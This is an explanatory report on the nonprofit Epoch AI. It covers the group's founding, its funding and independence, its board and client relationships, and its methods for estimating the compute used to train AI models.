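# Epoch AI: its founding, its funding and its role in measuring AI trends

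## What Epoch AI is and how it was founded

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that collects data on how much computing power goes into AI systems, what they cost, what they can do and how fast these things change. Seven people founded it in April 2022, most of them volunteers who had spent their free time compiling records of AI models. Epoch tests and tracks AI systems but does not develop them. Jaime Sevilla, who has led it from the start, argued in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that such a group is needed because a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about AI, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view.

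### Compute, FLOP and benchmarks

The AI models Epoch tracks are programs with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the process of setting them. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired result, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this is simple arithmetic on decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

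The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. (FLOP/s, which looks similar, is a speed: the number of operations a chip performs in a second.)

Compute is one of the few properties that researchers can measure on the same scale for a 1950s program and a current chatbot, and models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. Compute only measures what went into a model, so researchers use benchmarks to measure what it can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which researchers score every model in the same way. Epoch's best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

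### Open Philanthropy, the main funder

Most of Epoch's money has come from one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient's largest backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It chooses causes based on how much is at stake, how few others are working on the problem and how much a grant could change. Its staff rate advanced AI highly on these criteria because they think it could cause a global catastrophe, through misuse or because people lose control of it, and they saw few other funders paying for work to prevent this. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

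Coefficient Giving is Epoch's main source of income and also uses its work. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's grants on AI governance and policy, provided a testimonial for Epoch's 2025 impact report (Epoch AI, 2026). He said the funder's AI strategy depends a good deal on AI timelines, which are estimates of when very powerful AI might arrive. He added that Epoch's reports often supply the numbers for the funder's own analysis.

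### From a spreadsheet to an organisation

Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and studied mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University. In his first year there, he gave a talk on rationality and artificial intelligence at his old high school. Pablo Villalobos, then a student at the school, attended. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) traces Epoch's origins to that talk. Sevilla began a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. Stuck at home during the pandemic, he was surprised to find that nobody was systematically tracking how machine learning had changed over the years. He and Villalobos began going through hundreds of academic papers in their spare time, recording how much computing power and data each significant model had used.

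In an online post, *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, Sevilla asked for volunteers who could give about an hour a week to a shared spreadsheet. He wanted one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main field. Anyone who could work out the number of parameters in a standard image-recognition network from its design was qualified. The project was then counting parameters, which measure a model's size, and not yet FLOP. In 2021, Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón released the first results, which covered systems from 1952 to 2020. Sevilla described them as the biggest public dataset of parameter counts he knew of and again invited others to join.

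Sevilla put his PhD on hold, and the group moved on to training compute. Early in 2022 it published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, with the data and an interactive chart. In the announcement of its founding, Epoch AI said the volunteers had documented just over 100 AI models by then, so Henshall's claim that they had documented every significant model ever created is too generous. The paper spread quickly online, and Our World in Data, *The Economist* and the OECD all featured the work.

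Sevilla then sought philanthropic funding. In April 2022 the volunteers held their first retreat, where they decided to form an organisation and chose the name Epoch with help from a Twitter poll. Documents from that year use only "Epoch"; "AI" was added later. The volunteers then publicly announced the organisation and a plan to hire two to four full-time staff that summer, on salaries of $60,000 to $80,000. Some sources date Epoch to 2021, when the volunteer project began, and others to 2022, when it became an organisation.

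### The seven founders

Six of the seven founders had worked on the compute dataset. The seventh, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, known as Edu Roldán, is a software developer. Epoch has revised some of the biographies in its announcement since 2022. Lennart Heim's, for example, now lists him at RAND, an American think tank he joined later. The outside affiliations below therefore come from a July 2022 paper, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues).

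| Founder | Role in the announcement | Outside affiliation, July 2022 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | Director | University of Aberdeen | Mathematics and computer science; technological forecasting |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Associate director | MIT's computer science and AI laboratory | Economics of computing; led strategy at the forecasting site Metaculus, advised the UK government, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
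| Lennart Heim | Strategy specialist | Centre for the Governance of AI | The role of compute in AI policy |
| Pablo Villalobos | Staff researcher | None | Mathematics and computer science; former software engineer |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Research fellow | University of Tübingen | Models of how soon and how fast advanced AI will develop |
| Anson Ho | Staff researcher | None | Physics degree from St Andrews |
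| Edu Roldán | Senior software engineer | Not an author of the paper | Software development |

Some of them, including Heim, had main jobs elsewhere. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu later left to start their own organisations.

### The purpose, in 2022 and now

In its founding announcement, Epoch set out to clarify "when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed". Transformative AI meant systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch planned to gather data on trends in machine learning and extend them forward, and to build quantitative models that predict when advanced AI will arrive. Each kind of work was meant to support the other, since a forecasting model needs growth rates as inputs, and building the model shows which growth rates matter most.

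Epoch's early publications fit this plan closely. Ho wrote long explanations of two forecasting models by researchers at Open Philanthropy. The better known, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, uses biological quantities, such as the computation done in a human brain, to estimate how much compute a transformative system would need, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Such a model needs a record of past training compute.

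Epoch AI has reworded its mission over time. By 2024 its staff page, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, gave the mission as understanding the future of AI. In June 2025 Sevilla described it as "improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI". The current page about the organisation, *Making sense of AI*, defines the mission in terms of AI's "drivers, progress, and impact".

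Epoch began by asking when and how one event would happen, and it now studies the whole course of the technology, whether or not that event is coming. Its intended audience is now society at large, but in 2022 it was grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers making decisions about "AI strategy", a term used mostly by people concerned with the long-term effects of advanced AI.

The third change is the promise of neutrality, which was not in the 2022 announcement. There, Epoch explained why its questions mattered by citing an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on why the speed of AI progress matters for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* expressed the hope of enabling better governance during the economic transition that advanced AI would bring. Epoch now writes that it "was founded" to help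 people understand AI from a neutral perspective. This account simplifies the history a little, because the founders wanted to replace guesswork with evidence for a particular group of decision-makers who shared a specific concern about advanced AI.

Sevilla spelled out in 2025 what neutrality covers. Epoch makes no official policy recommendations and takes no position on whether advancing AI will turn out well for society. He said its staff are split on that question. Epoch will take on projects that speed up or slow down AI development, as long as their main purpose is public understanding. It will also describe a policy's effects, such as how many developers a rule based on training compute would cover. Epoch still makes forecasts, and its neutrality doesn't imply that it had lobbied before. But someone who gave money or time in 2022 could fairly have seen Epoch as part of an effort to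 reduce the risks of AI, and the later wording supports that reading much less.

### Starting under a sponsor

For roughly its first three years, Epoch operated under a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, rather than as a separate legal charity. Rethink Priorities is a research nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that houses a new project within its own legal entity. It usually receives the project's grants, employs its staff, handles its accounting and taxes, and takes legal responsibility for it. Rethink Priorities says that it charges a fee to oversee a project's finances and share its own tax-exempt status, while the founders keep their decision-making authority.

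Sponsorship lets a new group accept its first grant without setting up a charity, and saves it from hiring payroll or employment law specialists it doesn't have enough work for. Rethink Priorities listed Epoch among the early projects in a programme that also offered help with hiring, finance, events and communications. In a testimonial on Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page, Sevilla said the team had freed "hundreds of hours of work" and that Epoch could not have managed its recent hiring rounds without it. A sponsor is unlikely to publish criticism of itself, but Epoch gave the team similar credit in its own report for 2022.

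In early 2025 Epoch left its sponsor and became an independent 501(c)(3), a US charity that pays no federal income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch highlighted only one consequence, that it now had its own board of directors, and gave no further reason for the move.

Epoch's growth probably had a lot to do with its separation from its sponsor, Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities expected the seven projects it sponsored or incubated in 2024 to spend a total of $6.45 million. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before, so its 2024 spending was about $2.9 million, close to half of that total. Sponsors also tend to charge a percentage of income, often 6 to 10%. At that rate, the $10.3 million Epoch raised in 2025 would have cost it between $600,000 and $1 million in fees, enough to pay for its own operations team. By March 2026,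 Epoch's staff page listed a head of operations and three associates, for general operations, finance and personnel.

### Size and leadership

At the end of 2022 Epoch had 13 people, equivalent to 9 full-time employees. Henshall also counted 13 employees in June 2024, though more of them may have been full-time by then. Epoch reported 21 full-time staff for 2025. Epoch AI's *Head of People*, a job advertisement from about late July 2026, lists a staff of around 30 and a plan to reach around 70 within six to eight months. That is the latest published figure, and if hiring has gone to plan, the current number is already well above it.

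Sevilla still runs the organisation, now as chief executive officer, according to Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page. Its *María de la Lama* page lists de la Lama, whose background is in philosophy, communications and nonprofit operations, as chief operating officer. Staff work from several countries, and the organisation has an office in Berkeley, California.

### What Epoch produces today

- Public databases, which Epoch calls data explorers, on AI models and their training compute, chips, data centres and AI companies. One of the newest, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduced in November, follows AI chips by country of import and puts 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 in the United States. Another, on how people use ChatGPT, came out in October, as Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced.
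- Benchmarks, chiefly FrontierMath, with newer work on unsolved mathematics problems, long programming projects and cybersecurity.
- Tests of new models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026 with 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.
- Short analyses built around a single chart, a newsletter of commentary called Gradient Updates, podcasts and longer reports. In 2025 Epoch published 38 of the short analyses, 40 newsletter issues and 14 reports and papers.
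- Economic models, such as GATE, a simulation of how investment in AI could automate work and speed up growth.
- Paid research and advice for governments, AI companies, investors and other nonprofits, 13 engagements in 2025.

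## Who pays for Epoch AI, and how to judge its independence

One grantmaker has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022. The other large donors with published amounts have given a little over $2 million in total. Epoch also sells research and advice, and some of its customers are the AI companies whose models it tests. This gives a few outsiders power over an organisation that is only useful if people trust its figures, though none of it shows that anyone has distorted them.

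### The grants

Epoch publishes a list, *Funders*, of every donation of $70,000 or more. In November 2026, the list included nine grants from Coefficient Giving, which made the first six under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

| Date on Epoch's list | Funder's name at the time | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
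| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $4,132,488 | General support, over two years |
| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Compute budget |
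| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | | **$47,845,707** | |

About $44.2 million of the total, or 92%, was general support, which the recipient can spend on anything within its mission. The other four grants were for specific purposes. "Worldview investigations" was Open Philanthropy's term for research on the big, uncertain assumptions behind its own giving. The $70,000 grant was partly for a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the FrontierMath problems, according to the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. Their results would provide a human score to compare with the models' scores.

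Open Philanthropy classed its first grant to Epoch under "potential risks from advanced AI" and described Epoch as a group forecasting transformative AI (*Epoch — General Support (2022)*). By April 2023 it was describing the work more broadly, as research on the pace of AI progress and its economic effects, but it kept Epoch in the same risk programme. Epoch is officially neutral, but this funding comes from a budget for reducing the dangers of AI.

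At least early on, Epoch got all the funding it asked for. After receiving its first $1.96 million, it sought $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023. Open Philanthropy's April 2023 grant was about $850,000 more than Epoch had sought.

### One grant with two dates

Epoch dates the $4,132,488 grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates it to February 2025. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and it pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The amounts match to the dollar, so this is almost certainly one grant. Counting both entries would overstate the total by $4.1 million.

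The $4.1 million grant doesn't overlap with the $8.5 million of April 2025 either. An older version of Epoch AI's funding list, *Our Funding*, with entries up to January 2025, included the $4.1 million under April 2024 but not the $8.5 million. The current list includes both.

Most likely, Open Philanthropy agreed to the grant in April 2024 and formally awarded it in February 2025, when Epoch was leaving its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and could take the money in its own name. The new corporation's first tax return fits this timing. The corporation took in only $180,010 in 2024, according to the figures reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, so the grant can't have reached it that year. Open Philanthropy could instead have paid Rethink Priorities in 2024, but then the February date is harder to explain.

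### The funder's share

The share of listed gifts takes four steps to work out:

1. Coefficient Giving's nine grants add up to $47,845,707.
2. The other donations with stated amounts add up to $2,211,000.
3. The two together make $50,056,707.
4. Dividing the first figure by the third gives 0.956, or 95.6%.

The second figure covers seven donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the fund's main backer, gave $600,000, so more than half of the remainder comes largely from him. Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000, the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner $200,000, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio $165,000, and Carl Shulman and Girish Sastry $100,000 each. By the same calculation, Coefficient Giving's share was 93% before the gifts of October 2026, so Epoch's dependence on it has grown slightly.

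Epoch's list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for a December 2025 donation from Schmidt Sciences, which paid for a pilot of a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. These omissions probably don't matter much, because the missing donations would have to exceed $3.1 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share below 90%. Manifund's *Epoch AI*, Epoch's account on a site where donors fund charitable projects, shows five gifts totaling $5,975.

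Client fees make a bigger difference. In 2025 Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and clients together, 40% more than in 2024, so it raised about $7.4 million in 2024 and $17.7 million over the two years. Combining the years avoids having to choose a date for the $4.1 million. Open Philanthropy gave $12.7 million of the total, or about 72%. Other listed gifts came to about $1.5 million, which leaves roughly $3.5 million, a fifth of the total, for client fees, small gifts and the Schmidt Sciences donation.

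The estimate is rough, because Epoch may have counted parts of a multi-year grant in different years. For 2025 alone, the same subtraction leaves only about $345,000 for 13 paid engagements, which looks too low for work at commercial prices. Still, Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's income for 2024 and 2025 was probably nearer 70% than 96%. The share is probably higher for 2026, since its three grants that year total $26.1 million.

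Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, about half of what it raised. Even so, in January 2026 it was seeking another $3 million and thought it could make good use of $10 million beyond that.

### Paid work

Epoch's client list includes AI developers, investors in them and public bodies that may regulate them. The list may omit engagements worth less than $30,000, and it gives no prices.

| Type of client | Client | Work |
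|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI | Development of FrontierMath; in 2026, an audit of its data and a tool for checking answers to unsolved problems |
| | Google DeepMind | A report on AI in 2030; model evaluations; in 2026, a FrontierMath test of its "AI co-mathematician" |
| | xAI | Evaluation of Grok 4's mathematical ability |
| | Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark, 2024 |
| | Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations |
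| Public bodies | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; UK AI Security Institute; EU AI Office | Consultations |
| | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (UK) | Analysis of successive generations of AI chips |
| Investors | Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs | Consultations |
| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on scaling up reinforcement learning |
| Nonprofits | EPRI, an energy research institute | Report on the power demand of AI training |
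| | Stanford's AI Index | Report on the cost of AI development |
| | METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | A benchmark of long software projects |

It isn't always clear whether a funder is a client or a donor. Epoch now lists Sentinel Bio's $165,000 as donations, but its older list had Sentinel Bio under collaborations. Sevilla, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, used the work for Sentinel Bio as an example of a paid service. The client got a short private report, and Epoch published the data.

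Before taking a client, Epoch asks whether the work would deepen its understanding of AI, whether the client makes important decisions about AI and whether Epoch could learn from it. Epoch also applies three tests that directly concern its independence.

- **Public release.** Epoch prefers work that it can publish. It makes exceptions, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive matters.
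- **Editorial independence.** Epoch asks whether it will have full control over anything publishable. This question was missing from the otherwise similar list that Sevilla published in June 2025, so Epoch seems to have added it later.
- **Market price.** Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't end up subsidising large companies. Any profit goes back into its mission, mostly into public research.

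These are sensible questions, but Epoch judges the answers itself, and it describes them as things to weigh rather than fixed requirements. Charging clients the market price protects donors' money, but it also gives Epoch more reason to keep those clients. Epoch's preference for clients who make important decisions about AI also leads it towards the organisations with the most at stake in its findings.

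Epoch's report on AI in 2030 shows why its independence is hard to judge, because Google DeepMind paid for it. Epoch examined the obstacles that might stop developers from scaling up their models and found that each could probably be overcome. That conclusion suits a company investing heavily in scaling, though it may well be right, and nothing in the record suggests that Google DeepMind influenced it. Google DeepMind also paid for the paper that led to the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch now ranks Google's models against those of its competitors.

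Some research groups avoid the problem by refusing such clients. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Rethink Priorities sponsors, has a policy, set out in its *Governance*, of taking no money from for-profit organisations. If Epoch did the same, it would lose its AI company clients and their feedback, and would depend even more on Coefficient Giving.

### Shares in AI and chip companies

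Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within what it calls a diversified portfolio. Its stated reason is that the shares should rise if AI advances quickly, giving it more to spend when its work matters most, and that although they may fall if AI stalls, its work will then be less needed.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the holdings also give Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures. Investors read its data on chip sales and data centre construction, and it advises two investment firms directly. A portfolio of AI stocks would very likely include Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind is a client. Epoch has not published the portfolio's size or the names of the companies in it. The older version of its funding page put the holdings under the heading "Conflict of Interest", while the current one covers them in a list of common questions.

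Donations, client fees and shares all give Epoch a mild incentive to find that AI is progressing quickly. Coefficient Giving funds Epoch because it thinks advanced AI could be enormously important, AI companies benefit when people believe that progress is fast, and the shares gain value if it is. An Epoch finding that AI is speeding up, or that some obstacle is surmountable, therefore deserves a little more scrutiny than a finding that progress has slowed. But Coefficient Giving also has a reason to want accurate numbers, because it uses them in its own planning and would lose money if they were exaggerated.

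### Who could end the funding

A reader judging a research group's independence can ask who could end its funding, who sits on its board, who owns its output and what it discloses.

Coefficient Giving is the only funder whose withdrawal could force Epoch to shrink drastically. In 2025 Epoch received about $1.7 million from all other sources, enough for four months of that year's spending. The $5.3 million it raised but did not spend would have lasted about another year. That reserve will cover less time if Epoch grows to 70 staff as planned. At the 2025 cost of about $240,000 per full-time employee, 70 staff would cost nearly $17 million a year, and the October 2026 grant would cover that cost for about 16 months.

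The best argument that this dependence does little harm is that so much of the money is general support. A funder that buys a particular report can complain about its conclusions or decline to buy the next one. With a general grant, Epoch chooses its own topics, and one unwelcome chart is unlikely to lose it much funding. A large grant paid in advance also lets it turn down clients who want control over the results. Relying on many small donors would not necessarily make Epoch freer, since it would need to spend more time fundraising and might drift towards topics that attract attention.

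But general grants still come up for renewal. Staff who expect to need another $20 million can guess what the funder would like without being told, and that pressure wouldn't appear in a contract. It would affect which subjects Epoch studies more than the numbers it publishes. Epoch could publish accurate estimates and still neglect questions that don't interest a funder focused on catastrophic risk.

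One donor's dominance can also discourage others. In a comment on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a regrantor (someone who gives away money on other donors' behalf) judged Epoch's work far better than any competitor's, but gave only a token amount because funding Epoch wasn't the regrantor's comparative advantage. The regrantor encouraged others to give, but if they all reason the same way, Epoch will continue to depend on its main funder.

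### Who sits on the board

A charity's board appoints its director and is responsible for its finances, so the board would have to resist any pressure from a funder. In January 2026 Epoch's board had four members, Sevilla, de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Sevilla and de la Lama run the organisation, and Davidson and Cotra both built much of their careers at Open Philanthropy, its main funder.

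Epoch's 2022 launch announcement named Davidson as an adviser. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, which made its first grant to Epoch that June. He has since left Open Philanthropy. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists him as a senior research fellow at the research group and includes a spell at the UK AI Security Institute, now one of Epoch's clients.

Cotra, the author of the biological anchors model, has the more recent tie. She joined the funder in 2016, and Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra* lists her as a senior advisor. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* describes those roles as past and lists her among METR's technical staff, so it is probably the more recent page. She led the funder's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on the strategy for its AI giving in 2025, the year of the $8.5 million grant. Epoch's impact report doesn't say when she joined the board, and there is no evidence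 that she had a say in that grant. Her move to METR weakens her tie to the funder, but METR is one of Epoch's clients.

She did not officially replace anyone, but the line-up had changed since Epoch became a corporation. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024) lists Tamay Besiroglu as chief executive in December 2024, Davidson as vice president, Sevilla as treasurer, and de la Lama as secretary and chief financial officer. Besiroglu left in 2025 to co-found Mechanize. Epoch AI still described de la Lama as a board member in late November 2025. Its April 2026 staff page, the latest evidence for all four, grouped Davidson, Cotra, Sevilla and de la Lama together.

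Former employees of a funder don't have to do what it wants, and Davidson and Cotra know the subject unusually well. Epoch still does poorly on this test, but it could easily fix the problem by adding two or three directors who have never worked for Coefficient Giving or a client. It already has outside advisers, including Neil Thompson of MIT, but they can't overrule management.

### Who owns the output

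Epoch does best where it collects and publishes its own data, because anyone can check the entries. A funder would find it hard to distort a public database for long without someone noticing. The same Manifund regrantor once thought Epoch was wrong to use a model's total parameter count when only some parameters are active at a time, but Epoch then published an argument for its method that the regrantor found compelling.

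Commissioned work needs more care because outsiders can't check Epoch's private reports to clients, even where it releases the underlying data. Ownership of benchmarks also matters. Sevilla acknowledged in 2025 that OpenAI's special access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in its models' scores. He promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by selling access to any company. He was also wary of testing models before their release, because a confidentiality agreement might stop Epoch from sharing what it learned.

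### What Epoch discloses

Epoch names its large donors, with dates and nearly all the amounts, and most of its clients, with the work they bought. Sevilla has also promised that Epoch will tell all contributors to a benchmark who is funding it, and will name the funders when it releases the benchmark. With this information, readers can check whether a company that appears in an Epoch report also paid for it.

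The most important missing information is how much each client paid Epoch. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the roughly $3.5 million in fees from 2024 and 2025 came mostly from one client or was spread over a dozen. Epoch's 2025 tax return should narrow this down, because the short form it used for 2024 is only for small charities, and the full form separates gifts from fees and reports what the directors and top staff earn. The full form won't break the fees down by client, so only Epoch can show how much it depends on any one AI company.

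## Estimating the computation used to train a model

Much of Epoch's other work draws on its database of AI models, and training compute is one of the database's most used figures. Developers often don't publish that figure, so Epoch estimates it from the information they do publish. In November 2026 the database covered 3,731 models and had a training compute figure for 1,429 of them (38%), according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields.

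### Which models get in

Epoch includes a model if reliable documents show that it existed, if it learns, and if someone trained it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* illustrates the last rule with early work on neural networks. Epoch includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first learning machines, even though it has no paper of its own, but excludes a purely theoretical study of similar systems.

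About 30% of the models, 1,128 in all, also count as notable. A notable model meets at least one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, normally on a recognised benchmark
- historical importance, even without a record result
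- similar importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff

The cost test gets harder to meet as training gets more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million to train, so a model now qualifies on cost alone only if its training cost roughly $5 million or more.

Epoch AI's definitions don't all match. The database's main page still sets the citation threshold at 1,000. It also defines frontier models as the top 10 by training compute at the time of release, but the guide to the fields uses the top 5. Anyone who needs a consistent set can ignore the "frontier" label and rank the models by compute directly.

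Epoch finds notable models through literature reviews, news, benchmarks and leading companies' announcements, so they are not a random sample of AI research. It usually adds prominent models within days, but lesser-known ones can take months, so an apparent drop in the newest data may only reflect the delay. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse for anything before 2010.

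### What one record contains

Epoch uses Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, as its sample record. The fields include the developer, its country, the release date, the model's tasks and whether the public can download the model. Other fields record that the model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 1,728 hours.

The record also includes notes on Epoch's reasoning, so a reader can redo the calculations. The notes for Llama 2 70B give one estimate of 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, based on the chips' running time, and another of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, based on the model's size and training data. The recorded value, about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, lies between them.

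Most of Epoch's records are incomplete. Epoch has a parameter count for 64% of models and the type of chip for 32%. It knows how efficiently the developer used those chips for only 63 models, about 2%.

### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of its training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer runs through the same data twice, each token counts twice.

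The 6 is the number of operations for one parameter and one token:

1. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. It multiplies an input by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP.
2. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to reduce the error. It calculates how the error depends on the parameter, and also how it depends on the input, so that it can correct earlier layers. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, so this adds 4 FLOP.

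Sevilla, Heim and colleagues argued in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* that the backward pass often takes close to twice as many operations as the forward pass.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, is a good test because Meta published the inputs for both the operation count and the hardware estimate. Its Llama Team reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The operation count is therefore

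6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reported the same total, and Epoch AI lists it too. The agreement is weak confirmation, though, because Meta probably used the same formula.

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. N should then be the number of active parameters, as Epoch AI states in its guide to estimation methods, *Estimation*. For a model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total parameter count would make the estimate ten times too high. Other researchers also count only active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data.

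Some parameters need almost no arithmetic. A model's embedding table stores a list of numbers for each possible token, and the model only looks them up. This matters for small models, where embedding tables can hold a large share of the parameters. Epoch counted the operations layer by layer for the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula with all 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third more, mainly because of the embedding tables. In Llama 3.1 405B, such a table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, only half a percent of the total.

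### Counting chips and hours

The hardware estimate needs no information about the model's design:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into training the model. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

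For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of running time on NVIDIA H100 chips, added up over all the chips. That is 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
2. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format Meta used, according to NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
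3. Meta measured utilisation of 38–43% in different stages of training, and 41% with 16,384 chips and text sequences of 8,192 tokens. At 41%, the estimate is 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 19% higher than the operation count. Two adjustments close most of the gap.

The chips were not training all the time. Over one 54-day period, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from hardware faults, and spent a little over 90% of the time on useful training. If Meta's chip-hours include the lost time, as they probably do, the hardware estimate falls to about 4.1 × 10²⁵.

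The operation count, however, is slightly too low because it leaves out part of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same sequence. NVIDIA's fuller count for this model is about 9% higher at 8,192 tokens per sequence, which also brings the total to about 4.1 × 10²⁵.

The estimate is still uncertain by a few percent. Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, and attention takes much more computation at those lengths. The model's chip-hours may also include work done after the main training run.

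Without Meta's utilisation figure, an outsider would have had to assume a rate between 30% and 50%, and the estimate could have ranged from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. For this reason, Epoch prefers the operation count when it has enough information for both methods.

### When the developer discloses little

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training compute, for example, from incomplete information about hardware. It started from what it knew about the training of Grok 3 and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours, eight times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and warned that xAI's public statements were "often vague". Epoch puts the total compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

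Those two figures are only roughly consistent. At the H100's 16-bit speed, 246 million hours would produce 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only at 57% utilisation, which is above Epoch's typical range. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI may have used a faster number format for some of the work, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate.

Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it lists a figure of 3.4 × 10²⁵. The top of the range is nine times the bottom, but the whole range is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for the EU's extra duties. The estimate is rough, but the model is far enough from the threshold for it to be precise enough to place the model above it.

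Epoch had even less information about Claude Opus 4. It guessed that training took 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on the model's place above the smaller Sonnet models in Anthropic's range.

If a company reveals almost nothing, Epoch can infer compute from benchmark scores:

1. It collects scores for models whose training compute it knows.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
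3. It finds the point on the curve that matches the unknown model's score and reads off the compute.
4. It takes the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

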